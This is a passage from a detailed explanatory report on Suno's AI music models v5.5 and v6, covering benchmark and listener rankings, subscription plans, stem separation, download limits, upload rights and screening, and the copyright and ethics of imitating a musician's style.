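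The overall score hardly changed between v5.5 and v6, but harmony and melody rose by 5.4 points and rhythm fell by 2.8. The researchers had two other AI models judge the same songs, and both also rated v6 better on harmony and worse on rhythm, so a quirk of MusicFlamingo is unlikely to explain the changes. They could still be due to chance, because all three models judged the same recordings and only 114 of the requirements concern harmony or melody.

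### How far to trust the automatic judge

To check MusicFlamingo, Liu and colleagues had music experts rate 100 songs without knowing which system had made them. When the experts scored one song above another made for the same request, MusicFlamingo ranked the two in the same order 79.6 percent of the time (117 of 147 pairs). Guessing would be right half the time, and CLAP, the program that Plitsis and colleagues relied on, was right 62.6 percent of the time. However, only one expert rated each requirement, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed.

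Many of the judge's mistakes should cancel out over 100 requests, but it still can't reliably rank systems with close scores. It scored MiniMax Music 3.0 above the best version of ACE-Step, 77.0 to 76.3, while experts in a separate blind test on the same requests gave ACE-Step the higher average. Since human judges reversed a 0.7-point gap, the 0.1-point gap between v5.5 and v6 doesn't show which is better. The rise of more than eight points from v4 to v5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. Suno v5.5 also came first of the four systems in the experts' test, though they didn't hear any other Suno version.

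One of the researchers, Yu Cheng, works at Kunlun Tech, the company behind Mureka. The requests also came from Mureka's users, and Kunlun may have tuned its own models for requests like these. This matters for comparisons between Suno and Mureka, although v5.5 and v6 both scored slightly higher than Mureka's best model (81.2). It matters little for comparisons between Suno's own versions.

None of these scores measure how well the music suits a particular person. The experts were told to remove personal preferences from the checklists and to ignore whether they liked a song. A listener who hates flutes would still have to give the battle music full marks for including them.

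### Several attempts can matter as much as a new version

The same paper introduces MIRA, a program that improves a song by rewriting its prompt. MIRA writes a checklist for the request, looking up any artist or setting the user mentions, and generates a first song. MusicFlamingo scores that song, and a language model writes new prompts meant to fix the weak points without losing the strong ones. The program repeats this with the most promising results, up to nine songs, and returns the best.

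Liu and colleagues tested MIRA on open models, not on Suno. It raised ACE-Step 1.5's overall score from 67.6 to 76.3, close to Suno v4.5's score, and YuE2-3B's from 76.5 to 82.1. Keating and colleagues had concluded that prompts shape music less than the choice of model does, but they used semi-random prompts. With MIRA, each prompt responded to faults in an earlier song, and the effect was as large as that of several Suno updates.

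More than half of this gain may come from making more songs. On a subset of 20 requests, making nine songs from the original prompt and keeping the best added 4.1 points with ACE-Step and 3.2 with YuE2-3B, compared with 7.7 and 5.6 for the full method. Each Suno update up to v5.5 added between 2.2 and 3.2 points. The figures for MIRA are probably slightly too high, because MusicFlamingo both chose the songs and graded them, but the other two AI judges also found clear gains on the full set of requests.

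A Suno user can do much the same by hand, writing a list of what the song needs, listening for what is missing and changing the prompt to ask for it. Pressing Create five times produces ten songs and uses 50 credits. Unlike the experts, the user can include personal preferences in the list, such as a chorus no louder than the verse.

### What listeners prefer

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, plays people two pieces made from the same prompt and asks which they prefer, without naming the models. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* gave v4.5 a rating of 1065, v5 a rating of 1137 and v5.5 a rating of 1171. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

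$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

By this formula, listeners would choose v5 over v4.5 about 60 percent of the time and v5.5 over v5 about 55 percent. The second result, a margin of about 10 points, is close to what Shulman said about Suno's internal tests, in which listeners may prefer a new model by 10 or 15 percent. The improvement from v5 to v5.5 is probably real, because their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

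This leaderboard doesn't include v6. In early November, v6 had the top score, 1144 points, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a newer ranking for songs with vocals. The free v6-mini was second with 1132, and Mureka V9 had 1063. The newer ranking doesn't include older Suno models.

The two rankings don't reliably show how much better v6 is than v5.5, even though Mureka V9 appears in both. Mureka V9 was level with v5.5 on the first and 81 points behind v6 on the second, but the first ranking covers instrumental music and relies on votes from the public, while the second covers songs with vocals and counts only votes from evaluators the company has vetted. Suno may do better against Mureka when the music includes singing.

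The near tie between v6 and v6-mini is good news for people on the free plan, but the test may not show the larger model's strengths. Suno presents v6 as the model for people who know exactly what they want. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, user-contributed prompts have at most 200 characters, and evaluators can vote after hearing ten seconds of each track. A long prompt with precise instructions for the final chorus might reveal a clearer difference between the two models.

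### Why Suno replaced v5.5 after less than six months

Suno retired v5.5 for both legal and technical reasons. Warner Music Group and other record companies sued Suno in 2024 over the recordings used to train its models. Warner dropped its lawsuit in November 2025 in return for a licensing agreement, and its artists and songwriters were to control whether AI-generated music could use their voices and compositions, according to Engadget's *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno*. Suno also promised to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

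Suno released v5.5 four months after that agreement, but v6 was the first version it developed with the music industry. People who built Custom Models in the spring were therefore using a base model that Suno already planned to replace.

Brody, Suno's product chief, told Music Business Worldwide that the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data. The data included music that Warner selected but none from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno. Asked how v6 could be better without their recordings, he said much of a model's quality comes from its design and from how Suno tunes it to people's preferences. Suno also applied what it had learned about preferences from its earlier models, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. So v6 may well have inherited the old models' tendency to favor the average listener's taste, despite its new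 weights and training data.

### v6-wild and the Variety slider

According to Roo Knows, Brody said the models had overfitted to what people enjoy on average, which pushes the music toward pop. Suno offers v6-wild to paying users who want to avoid this. Brody told Engadget that musicians are often "not looking for the single best output" but for a brainstorming partner.

Suno hasn't explained how it made v6-wild, but weaker preference tuning would have this effect. In the earlier example of the polished and rough choruses, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 makes the rough chorus ten times as common. But preference tuning also teaches a model things nearly everyone wants, such as a clean recording and a song that holds together. A Japanese reviewer, whose launch-day notes Roo Knows summarizes, found about half of the songs from v6-wild broken and unusable, and couldn't reliably tell v6 from v5.5.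 These are one listener's impressions, but both are what we'd expect from the other evidence.

A Custom Model moves the output toward one musician's songs, while v6-wild makes it more varied generally and leaves the user to find something they like. Music from v6-wild can therefore be less average without being more personal. The two might work well together, but Suno describes Custom Models only as a way to fine-tune v6 and doesn't say whether they can run on v6-wild.

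The Variety slider also makes songs less predictable, but by changing the style prompt. The Japanese reviewer recommended turning it off because the rewritten prompts were shorter and weaker than the originals. Detailed prompts can lose the most this way, while someone who typed only "indie rock" may welcome the changes. If a Custom Model is selected, the arrangement patterns it has learned should remain, since the slider doesn't affect the model's weights.

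### Is an upgraded Custom Model still the same sound?

Suno says that upgraded Custom Models now run on v6, but it doesn't promise that they will sound the same.

There is good reason to expect some difference. If Custom Models are adapters, Suno probably had to retrain them for v6 on the stored songs, so that

$$\theta_{5.5} + \Delta_{5.5} \quad \text{became} \quad \theta_6 + \Delta_6.$$

Both terms changed, and only the uploaded songs stayed the same, so the new model should keep whatever the songs have in common. If all eight of the songwriter's folk recordings have fingerpicked guitar and a slow build, v6 has the same evidence for those traits that v5.5 had. But the base model's defaults determine whatever the eight songs don't, such as how a trumpet should sound if none of them has one. A model built from many consistent songs should change less than one built from six assorted ones.

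If v6 is weaker at rhythm, the beatmakers who liked how v5.5 copied their half-speed bridges have more reason to worry than songwriters who care mostly about chords. Musicians whose style is close to records owned by Universal or Sony might also notice a change, because v6 was trained on less music like theirs. Both are guesses, since nobody has measured how well either version learns a style.

No before-and-after comparisons of Custom Models seem to have appeared, but owners can make their own with the songs they generated on v5.5. An owner could play a friend two songs from the old Custom Model and one from the upgraded version, all with different lyrics, and ask which is by a different band. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In 20 rounds, 11 or more correct answers would suggest that the sound has changed, because guessing would do that well less than 4 percent of the time.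 The friend should try to ignore hiss and other differences in recording quality, which could reveal the answer even if the musical style hasn't changed.

This matters most to someone who was halfway through an album in September. They can keep the finished v5.5 songs and accept a small shift in sound, or remaster them with v6 so that the whole album has gone through the same model. Suno also offers a tutorial on getting results like those of past models.

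A third possibility is to build a new Custom Model from the best songs the old one made. These songs would give v6 direct examples of the sound the user wants to keep, but they could also pass on v5.5's faults. In its stricter wording, Suno also asks for tracks made outside Suno.

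## What each plan includes and what stem separation costs

The paid plans that include Custom Models and Voices start at $8 a month with yearly billing. Suno kept its prices and credit allowances the same between June and November 2026 while it replaced the models and limited downloads.

### The plans in June and November

The June figures below come from the price list Suno published at the time. The November figures come mainly from two directories that check the current list, Costbench's *All Suno Plans & Pricing* and *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. Rows without a date apply to both months.

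| | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $10, or $8 with yearly billing | $30, or $24 with yearly billing |
| Credits | 50 a day | 2,500 a month | 10,000 a month |
| Best model, June | v4.5-all | v5.5 | v5.5 |
| Best model, November | v6-mini | v6 and v6-wild | v6 and v6-wild |
| My Taste | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom Models | No | Up to three | Up to three |
| Voices | No | Yes | Yes |
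| Longest audio upload | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Stem separation | None | Auto Split, Split from Mix | Those two and Advanced Split |
| Suno Studio | No | No | Yes |
| Downloads, since 3 September | A few trial downloads | 20 a month | 60 a month |

The directories don't say which plans now include Voices, so that row assumes that Suno hasn't changed it since June.

A free user who uses all their credits every day gets about 1,500 a month, enough for 300 songs. That is 60 percent of Pro's allowance, so the main benefits of paying $10 for Pro are better models and more features.

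Suno has since added a fourth plan, Platinum. According to Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026), based on prices checked on 21 November, it costs $120 a month and includes 15,000 song credits, 120 downloads and Suno Studio. It also includes 20,000 credits for Visuals, a tool for making videos and images to go with songs. Suno sells visual credits separately from song credits (Brody, *Introducing Visuals*, 17 November 2026). For songs alone, Platinum is poor value because it offers 1.5 times Premier's credits at four times the price.

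Suno Studio, the main extra on Premier, is a browser-based audio workstation that Contrary Research describes as a mix of a conventional music-editing program and Suno's generator. Users can arrange recordings and generate new parts on a timeline. In August 2026 Suno added a chat bar and support for MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound, according to Music Week's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support and AI chat bar*. Roo Knows reported that Pro subscribers could not export MIDI files at that point because the option was available only in Studio.

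### Three ways to separate a song

A stem is one isolated part of a recording, such as the vocal or the bass. A user who wants quieter drums or a different guitarist first has to separate Suno's mixed file into stems.

Both Pro and Premier subscribers can do this. The Pro plan includes Auto Split, which divides a song into up to 12 stems for 50 credits, and Split from Mix, which extracts one instrument or voice and also returns a track with everything else. A singer could use Split from Mix to get a backing track for a concert. Only Advanced Split requires Premier. It lets users choose from nearly 100 instruments and can, for example, separate a cello from a violin.

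Suno's June price list was confusing because it listed two types of stem separation for Pro, then Advanced Split on the next line. That line was probably a mistake, because Suno's current help page, *How do I get stems?*, reserves Advanced Split for Premier.

Suno released the three modes on 11 June 2026, 11 weeks after v5.5 (*We've made improvements to Stem Separation*, 2026). Paying users already had stem separation. Suno had introduced it in June 2025 with eight stems, and by April 2026 both paid plans offered up to 12, according to *Spring Sale*. Before the June 2026 update, users had two options, which *Advanced Stem Separation* calls Auto and Vocal + Instrumental. Auto became Auto Split, and Vocal + Instrumental became Split from Mix once users could choose an instrument as well as the voice. Suno says Auto Split is less precise than the newer modes and sometimes labels instruments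 wrongly.

### Regenerated stems and fidelity

Suno says it creates stems by analyzing the mix and generating each part again with its latest model, rather than by cutting them out of the song.

Many conventional tools work by dividing up the sound. For each frequency at each moment, they estimate what share of the mix $x$ belongs to each part:

$$\hat{s}_i = m_i\,x, \qquad \sum_i m_i = 1.$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the estimated stem and $m_i$ is its share. Because the shares add up to 1, the stems add up to the original mix. But any sound the tool assigns to the wrong stem will appear in that stem, which is why you can often hear a faint cymbal behind an extracted vocal.

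A generated stem is instead a new recording that should match what the model heard:

$$\hat{s}_i \sim p(s_i \mid x, \text{"acoustic guitar"}).$$

This can remove the cymbal completely, but the new stems aren't guaranteed to add up to the original mix. If a loud drum hides a quiet guitar note, a conventional tool returns the note with some of the drum, while a generator creates a replacement note that may sound clean but differ from the original.

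A song made on Suno never had a separate guitar recording to recover, so a plausible guitar that fits the mix may be enough. When a real guitarist played the part on an uploaded recording, a regenerated stem might smooth out a late entry or a scraped string that the guitarist wanted to keep. Musicians who still have the separate tracks from their recording session can avoid this by using those.

The backing track from Split from Mix is probably generated too, because subtracting a newly generated vocal from the mix would leave traces of the original vocal wherever the two sound waves didn't match exactly. It is less clear whether Auto Split works this way, since Suno calls it the original option and links its latest separation technology to Advanced Split.

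Suno calls the separated stems "punchy, crisp, free of spill" but gives no measurements. A vocal stem with no cymbal audible behind it is clean, but it may still differ from the original song. Users can check for changed words, notes or timing by playing all the stems together and comparing them with the original.

### Ten credits or twenty?

Suno's help pages leave it unclear how many credits Split from Mix costs. The June version listed 10 credits per extraction, "20 credits total for both stems created". The September version lists 10 credits per stem. Each split produces two files, so the newer wording could mean 20 credits as before, or 10 if Suno doesn't count the backing track as a stem.

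The same ambiguity affects Advanced Split, which could cost 10 or 20 credits per instrument. Four instruments would cost 40 credits at the lower price and 80 at the higher one. Auto Split costs 50 credits regardless of how many stems it finds, so Advanced Split is cheaper for up to four instruments at the lower price, but only for one or two at the higher price. Users can find out which price applies by comparing their credit balance before and after a single split.

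They should also check that the instrument is in the song. Suno warns that requesting a missing one may use credits without producing a usable stem.

### A month on Pro

Suppose a Pro subscriber builds one Custom Model, presses Create 40 times and runs Auto Split on the three best songs. The month costs

$$100 + 40 \times 10 + 3 \times 50 = 650$$

credits, or 26 percent of the 2,500 in the plan. The 40 presses produce 80 songs, and the remaining 1,850 credits would pay for 370 more.

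Roo Knows reports a 100-credit fee for the Custom Model, though Suno doesn't mention a fee in its instructions. The fee has little effect on the total, since even a user who rebuilt the model four times while trying different sets of songs would need only 1,050 credits. Max Mode, which Suno recommends for consistent vocals, matters more for heavy users because, according to Roo Knows, it doubles the credits needed for every song.

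The songwriter's blind test of two folk models against ordinary v6 would use 350 credits, including those charged for building both models. That is 14 percent of Pro's monthly credits, which seems reasonable for finding out whether a Custom Model is worth using.

Monthly credits don't carry over. Subscribers who run out can buy more, which don't expire but work only during an active subscription. Costbench gives conflicting prices for these extra credits, from $4 for 500 to $8 for 2,500. It also reports that paying users get no free daily credits, but Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?* says they get 50 a day from the day after they run out until the next billing date. Suno is the better authority on its own service, though its page may be out of date because it still calls the free plan "Basic".

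### Why downloads can run out before credits

Paid plans had no download limit until September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. When Suno made its deal with Warner in November 2025, it said in *A new chapter in music creation* that downloading would require a paid account and that each plan would have a monthly download limit. Suno announced the limits in August 2026 in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, saying they make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music".

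A song counts as one download, regardless of how many times or in which formats the user downloads it, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Stems are included, so downloading a song and all 12 of its Auto Split stems still counts as one download. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month.

The limits also cover songs made before September. In an example from *Suno Download Limits*, a blog post by Suno's competitor Mubert, a Pro subscriber with 400 old songs would need 20 months to download them all. Some people had paid for a full year when downloads were unlimited, and Suno told them only that they could cancel.

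In the sample month on Pro, the subscriber makes 80 songs but can download just 20. Whether this matters depends on how many are worth keeping. On Pro, downloads run out first if each kept song takes fewer than

$$\frac{2{,}500}{20} = 125$$

credits to make, counting failed attempts. That is about 12 presses of Create, or 25 songs for every one kept. On Premier the threshold is about 167 credits, or 33 songs.

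Costbench cites users who needed far more attempts, from 20 to 100 or more generations for one satisfactory song. At 20 presses per song, a Pro subscriber's credits would cover only 12 finished songs a month, leaving eight downloads unused. These reports come from online complaints and discussions, so they probably overstate the typical number.

Users with a good Custom Model are more likely to reach the download limit, because they need fewer attempts to get a usable song. If two songs in three sounded right, as in Sonilo's trial, that would be 53 of the 80. Not every song that sounds right is worth releasing, but even half of those 53 would exceed the limit.

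Roo Knows calculates that 96 percent of a Pro subscriber's credits "can only ever become drafts". The arithmetic is correct, since 20 songs at 5 credits each use 100 of the 2,500 credits. But the figure makes the plan sound more wasteful than it is, because a songwriter who tries 20 versions before choosing one has used the other 19 to make that choice.

Extra downloads cost $2.99 each, according to Roo Knows, whose author saw the purchase screen on 3 September. Mubert found no price on Suno's help pages in October. If extra downloads cost $2.99, Premier is cheaper than Pro for anyone who downloads at least 27 songs a month. Premier subscribers can also get past the limit of 60 by finishing songs in Studio, where exports don't count as downloads.

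Free accounts can have up to seven trial downloads in total, for personal use only. Mubert, citing Suno's help centre, reports that this allowance applies to accounts opened before 3 September and that newer ones get only occasional trial downloads.

### Which limits affect personalization?

The most important difference between the plans is that free users can't build a Custom Model or set up a Voice. They can write a detailed My Taste profile, but its descriptions go to v6-mini. Paying users who work in several styles will probably reach the limit of three models before they run out of credits. Paid plans also allow longer uploads, which help with a live set or a long rehearsal recording, but few songs last more than eight minutes.

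Downloads, stem separation and Studio mostly affect what people do with a finished song. Every plan still includes unlimited playback on Suno and link sharing, so a couple can play their personal wedding song from the website. A band that wants to sell its album needs to download the files.

Stems can affect a Custom Model if the user adds instrumental versions of their own songs to reach the six-song minimum. If Split from Mix generates those instrumentals, the Custom Model would learn partly from Suno's generated version of the band instead of the band's own playing. Instrumentals exported from the original recording session would avoid this.

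Pro's limit of 20 downloads a month could matter to someone who wants to preserve the sound of an old v5.5 model by training a new one on its best songs. If the builder accepts only uploaded files, they would have to download each song first. Six songs would use six of the month's downloads, while 24 songs, the number in Sonilo's screenshot caption, would take two months to download or cost about $12 extra.

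## Who may upload what, and who owns the result

Suno requires users to own the rights to every song they upload for a Custom Model. This rule is easy to follow for someone who wrote, played and recorded everything alone, but harder when other people were involved. A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition (melody and words) and one in the recording, and they often belong to different people.

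### Four hard cases

Suno's terms of service in April 2026 also required users to guarantee that Suno could use their uploads, even to "train, develop, fine-tune or otherwise improve" its models, without getting permission from anyone else or owing them money. *Perpetual AI Training License Over User Submissions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes that version. Users therefore need the right to let Suno train on a song, which they may not have even if they are allowed to perform or sell it.

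One writer of a co-written song usually can't promise on their own that they have the right to upload it. US law generally lets a co-author grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other, but they must share any profits, and many other countries require everyone's consent. Suno's *Rights & Ownership* tells users to get permission for lyrics by another writer. A short written agreement between the co-writers would settle the matter, as long as it mentions AI training, because agreeing to put the song on Spotify doesn't cover that use.

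A musician signed to a label may have no right to upload her own released recording, even if she wrote the whole song, because the label typically owns the recording. She could record the song again, but recording contracts often forbid that for several years, and a publisher may control the composition. She would need to check her recording and publishing contracts, or ask the label and publisher.

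A band that records a cover owns its recording but not the song. The usual licence for selling a cover doesn't permit Suno to train on the composition, so covers don't belong in a Custom Model. Traditional songs that are out of copyright are fine if the arrangement is the band's own.

A producer's right to upload licensed samples depends on the licence. A producer who buys a drum loop can usually release songs that contain it, but he may have no right to let Suno reuse the loop or pass it on. The same goes for a beat leased from another producer. If the licence is unclear on this, the safest choice is to upload a mix without the loop.

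Users carry most of the risk of infringement. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a guide by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov, found no commitment by Suno to cover subscribers' costs if someone accuses them of infringing.

### What the screening can and can't detect

Suno also screens uploads. In October 2024, Suno (2024) announced that it was building technology from Audible Magic, which identifies known recordings, into its upload process. In March 2026, the lyrics company Musixmatch launched Sentinel, a detector for copyrighted lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musixmatch launches Pro for Labels*. Suno became its first customer, adopting it after a German court found Suno liable for copyright infringement, according to Interspace Music's *Suno Becomes First to Adopt Musixmatch Sentinel Copyright Tool*. AI Musicpreneur (2026) reported that by June, Brody was also naming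 ACRCloud, another audio-recognition company, as a partner.

In August, Shulman (2026) promised watermarks and fingerprints that would let other platforms recognize songs made on Suno (*How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*). These help trace finished songs but don't show whether people own what they upload. The same day, Suno updated its rules against uploading copyrighted material. Under its *Community Guidelines* (2026), penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban.

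The screening tools check whether an upload matches a known work, not who owns that work. A musician who uploads her own released songs may therefore trigger a match. This could be why Suno blocked a song owned by Gilliland, the podcast host. Whittaker (2026), in *Suno Uploaded Audio Matches Existing Work of Art*, describes similar complaints from June, some from people who said they had played and recorded the blocked keyboard parts themselves. He suggests that a keyboard's built-in accompaniment can cause a match.

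Whittaker found no official way to get a file cleared in advance. He recommends contacting Suno's support team with project files, separate tracks or distribution records. Suno lets users appeal enforcement decisions, but it's unclear whether that includes blocked uploads.

The opposite mistake, accepting music the uploader has no rights to, is harder to notice. Feld doubts that the screening catches music missing from the rights databases, such as an unreleased track that DJs pass around or an independent artist's EP. The artist would have no practical way to find out, because both the Custom Model and the songs behind it are private. *Your Voice, Your Style, Your Risk?* (Whittaker, 2026) also cites reporting by The Verge that the filters have sometimes failed to stop songs that were too close to existing ones.

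If Feld is right, the system protects well-documented catalogues best, though it sometimes gets in the way of the musicians who made them. Independent artists, who can least afford a lawsuit, get less protection.

### Should songs need as much proof as a voice?

Suno checks that the user's speech matches the singing for Voices, but Feld reports that it relies on a ticked box and the screening for Custom Models. He sees no obvious reason for the difference, since stealing a musician's sound also does harm.

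There is a reasonable case for treating voices and uploaded songs differently. A voice identifies a person, and someone who copies it can make her appear to sing words she would never sing. US law protects against this to some extent through the right of publicity, which The Conversation discusses in an article about imitations of famous singers. A voice is also easy to verify, because its owner can speak on demand. People can't prove in 30 seconds that they wrote six songs, and requiring them to play the songs would exclude producers who work entirely on a computer. Custom Models are also less useful for impersonation if they don't carry over the singer's voice, as Gilliland found.

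But a beatmaker's living may depend on his sound as much as a singer's depends on her voice, and the lack of a quick, perfect test is a poor reason to rely on a checkbox. Suno could ask for the evidence Whittaker recommends, at least when a file looks doubtful. It could also let musicians link their distributor accounts. Axios reports that Suno already works with TuneCore, which distributes independent artists' music. Such a link would prove more than the spoken phrase in one respect, because the phrase shows only whose voice it is, and a singer could pass that check even if her record contract forbids her to use Voices.

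The argument for using different tests is convincing, but it doesn't justify asking for so little proof of ownership. Account linking looks especially attractive because it could also prevent some wrongful blocks. It wouldn't help musicians who have never released anything, so Suno would still need to accept project files or similar evidence.

### What Suno may do with uploaded songs

Suno revised its terms on 26 March 2026, the day it released v5.5, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). It published new terms on 10 August, which took effect on 3 September. Users who objected had 30 days from that date to close their accounts, ConductAtlas reports.

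Under both versions, users keep their songs but give Suno a broad licence. ConductAtlas' *Broad License Grant to Suno Over All Content* quotes the spring wording, which made the licence worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. Suno may copy and modify the material, make new works from it and pass these rights on to others. The licence is non-exclusive, so users can still sell their songs or license them elsewhere. According to Terms.Law, the September version keeps these rights and covers using the material to improve Suno's AI models.

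This licence doesn't depend on whether a Custom Model is private. Privacy here concerns which users can generate songs with the model. Suno doesn't promise in its instructions to use the uploaded songs only for that model, and Terms.Law lists no exception for Custom Models.

Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024) already reserved the company's right to train its models on what users submit. ConductAtlas' *Use Of Content To Train AI Models* quotes similar wording from the notice of 23 June 2026, which also covers users' activity and chats. Suno can also train on voice recordings. According to ConductAtlas, Suno keeps biometric information, which can include these recordings, for at most three years after a user's last interaction.

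It is unclear whether Suno has trained a shared model on songs uploaded for Custom Models. Brody told Axios that v6 was trained on licensed Warner music and "Suno user data". That data could include uploads, or only the choices people make between two versions of a song. A musician who would object to Suno using her recordings to improve other people's songs should assume that it may do so.

Critics object to the terms of this exchange. PCAM's *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, which carries a "Say No to Suno" statement, compares the musician to an unpaid factory worker. The comparison goes too far when the musician gets a useful Custom Model in return, but the musician is still unpaid. ConductAtlas' *No Compensation for Content License Grant* quotes a clause in the September terms under which Suno and other users owe nothing for additional uses of the material.

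### Deleting a song doesn't undo everything

Under the 2024 privacy notice, users can email Suno to request deletion of their information. Suno may keep some of it to run the account, meet legal duties or deal with a legal case. It may also keep data that no longer identifies anyone. Suno has since revised the notice, so these terms may have changed.

Deletion could mean removing the recordings, the Custom Model, or whatever a shared model had learned from the recordings. The first two are easy. The third might require retraining the shared model without those songs, which Suno has not promised to do. An irrevocable licence also means a user can't withdraw permission later, though privacy law may give people in some places further rights over their personal data.

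Subscribers can recover very little from Suno under the contract. ConductAtlas quotes a limit on Suno's liability of $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is higher, which comes to $180 for a Premier subscriber paying monthly. Disputes go to individual arbitration instead of court. Given these limits, a musician may want to consider whether she would be comfortable with Suno using a valuable unreleased song forever before she uploads it.

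### Who owns songs made on each plan?

Suno's help pages contradict each other about who owns a song. In *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?*, Suno tells subscribers that they generally don't count as the owners of their songs, because Suno generated them. On another help page, it tells subscribers that they own their songs, and that Suno keeps ownership of songs made on the free plan.

Suno's terms are a better guide because they are the contract. Under them, Suno transfers to Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in songs generated from their submissions. The table follows Terms.Law's reading of the terms in force since September.

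| | Free | Pro and Premier | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Suno transfer its rights in the song? | No | Yes | Unclear, as the clause doesn't name this plan |
| Can the user sell the song? | No | Yes, after downloading it from Suno | Advertised, after downloading it from Suno |
| Can the user sell a Remix? | No | No | No |

A Remix is a song made with Suno's remix features, for example from a track that another user has let others remix. ConductAtlas reports that the original creator and the remixer own it jointly, to the extent that copyright exists in it. Neither can sell it, even after using a download on it.

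The free plan's terms don't say that Suno owns every song, although the help page does. Users still can't sell songs made on the free plan, and upgrading later doesn't automatically change that. Subscribers who cancel keep the commercial rights to songs they have already downloaded, so it makes sense to download anything worth releasing before cancelling.

Only the transfer clause determines whether a subscriber can use old Suno songs to build a new Custom Model. If she wrote the lyrics herself and nobody else contributed, Suno has transferred to her whatever rights it had, and she needs no one else's permission. She would probably meet the ownership rule, but not Suno's stricter request for tracks made outside Suno.

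### Does it wrong a musician to copy her style?

Imagine that a fan builds a Custom Model from six songs by an independent songwriter without asking her. The model repeats none of her melodies or words, but its songs sound like hers. The argument that he has wronged her goes like this:

1. Her sound is the product of years of her own work.
2. The fan used that work, through her recordings, to make songs that can compete with hers.
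3. Using someone's work to compete with them, without permission or payment, wrongs them.
4. Therefore, the fan has wronged her.

The usual reply is that copyright protects particular melodies, words and recordings but not style as such, so anyone may play slow folk songs with brushed drums. This is also a moral objection to the third premise, because musicians have long learned from their rivals' records. If each could charge for a style, the first people to play bossa nova could have stopped everyone else from playing it.

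But the reply applies only to the new songs, and the training could be unlawful even if their style is lawful. To build the model, the fan also copied six recordings to Suno's servers, and copyright does cover copying. One question in Universal and Sony's lawsuit against Suno is whether training an AI model on recordings without permission is fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

Suppose a second fan describes the songwriter's sound so well in a style prompt that ordinary v6 produces the same songs. If imitation is the wrong, both fans are equally guilty. But the second fan has done roughly what a producer does when asking a session guitarist for a certain feel, which few people would call wrong. The stronger complaint against the first fan is that he used the songwriter's recordings as raw material without her consent. The third premise should be about that use, so that it no longer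 implies that anyone owns a style.

The fan might answer that human musicians also use recordings as raw material when they learn from albums. But a guitarist needs years to absorb someone's style and adds habits of her own, while a Custom Model takes minutes and can then produce hundreds of songs a month, so it could do much more harm. This difference matters less if the fan makes one song for a friend's birthday and never releases it, because the second premise is then hard to defend. The musician whose recordings were used might still object, but she would have lost no audience.

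The argument is strong against someone who tunes a model on her songs and releases the results, and considerably weaker against private use. It is strongest if the model also repeats parts of her songs, because then the reply about style doesn't apply. Such repetition is a known failure of tuning on few examples.

Suno's principles are stricter than copyright law. "AI should help people create something new, not imitate someone else's work," Shulman wrote in August. Suno left artists' names out of the descriptions it used in training, and it replaces any artist's name in a user's prompt with musical characteristics. A Custom Model built from one artist's songs would imitate her far more precisely than a prompt containing her name could, which would violate Suno's stated principle even if every new melody were original.

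### Does copyright protect songs from your own Custom Model?

The limit on protecting style also affects musicians who use only their own work. In January 2025, a US Copyright Office report on material made with AI reaffirmed that copyright requires a human author and concluded that prompts alone aren't enough. People can still claim material they created themselves if it is perceptible in the result, as well as creative arrangements or changes, according to the summary of the test in *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service*, a blogger's analysis (VCG, 2026).

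The owner of a Custom Model contributes at least six finished songs as well as a prompt, but her claim to a new song depends on how much of her own expression a listener can find in it. If the model works as intended, the song has her slow build and her choice of instruments but none of her old melodies. Copyright wouldn't protect a slow build or a choice of instruments even if she had played every note herself. If the new song does contain one of her old choruses, copyright protects the chorus, but only because she wrote it for the earlier song. The model therefore adds less to her claim as it gets better at making something new in her style.

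She could argue that choosing the training songs was a creative act, like a photographer's choice of lens and light, but the comparison seems weak unless she also shapes the song afterward. A photographer can largely foresee the picture, while she can't predict the two songs she gets each time she presses Create.

Later developments haven't changed this much. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author. The owner of the image in that case had named a machine as its only author, so the court didn't decide how much human work is enough. Terms.Law, whose guide reflects Suno's prices in late November 2026, still concludes that US copyright probably doesn't cover music made entirely by AI. The UK has a special rule for computer-generated works that could favour Suno users, but no court has applied it to modern AI music.

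The songwriter with eight folk recordings can strengthen her claim to each new song by contributing more to it. Lyrics she writes herself belong to her on every plan, according to Suno's *What if I have a free plan but wrote my own lyrics?*. If she hums a melody and turns it into a Cover, her tune should still be audible in the result, so she has a good claim to that tune. She can also record her own guitar over the track or rearrange its stems, and keep dated drafts to show what she did. Copyright would protect those contributions, but probably not a drum part that Suno generated.

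A subscriber who contributes only a prompt and her Custom Model may be able to sell the song but not stop others from copying it. Terms.Law points out that Suno's restrictions are contractual, so they bind subscribers even when no copyright exists. She would have to use a download before selling the song, while a stranger who never agreed to Suno's terms might be free to reuse it.
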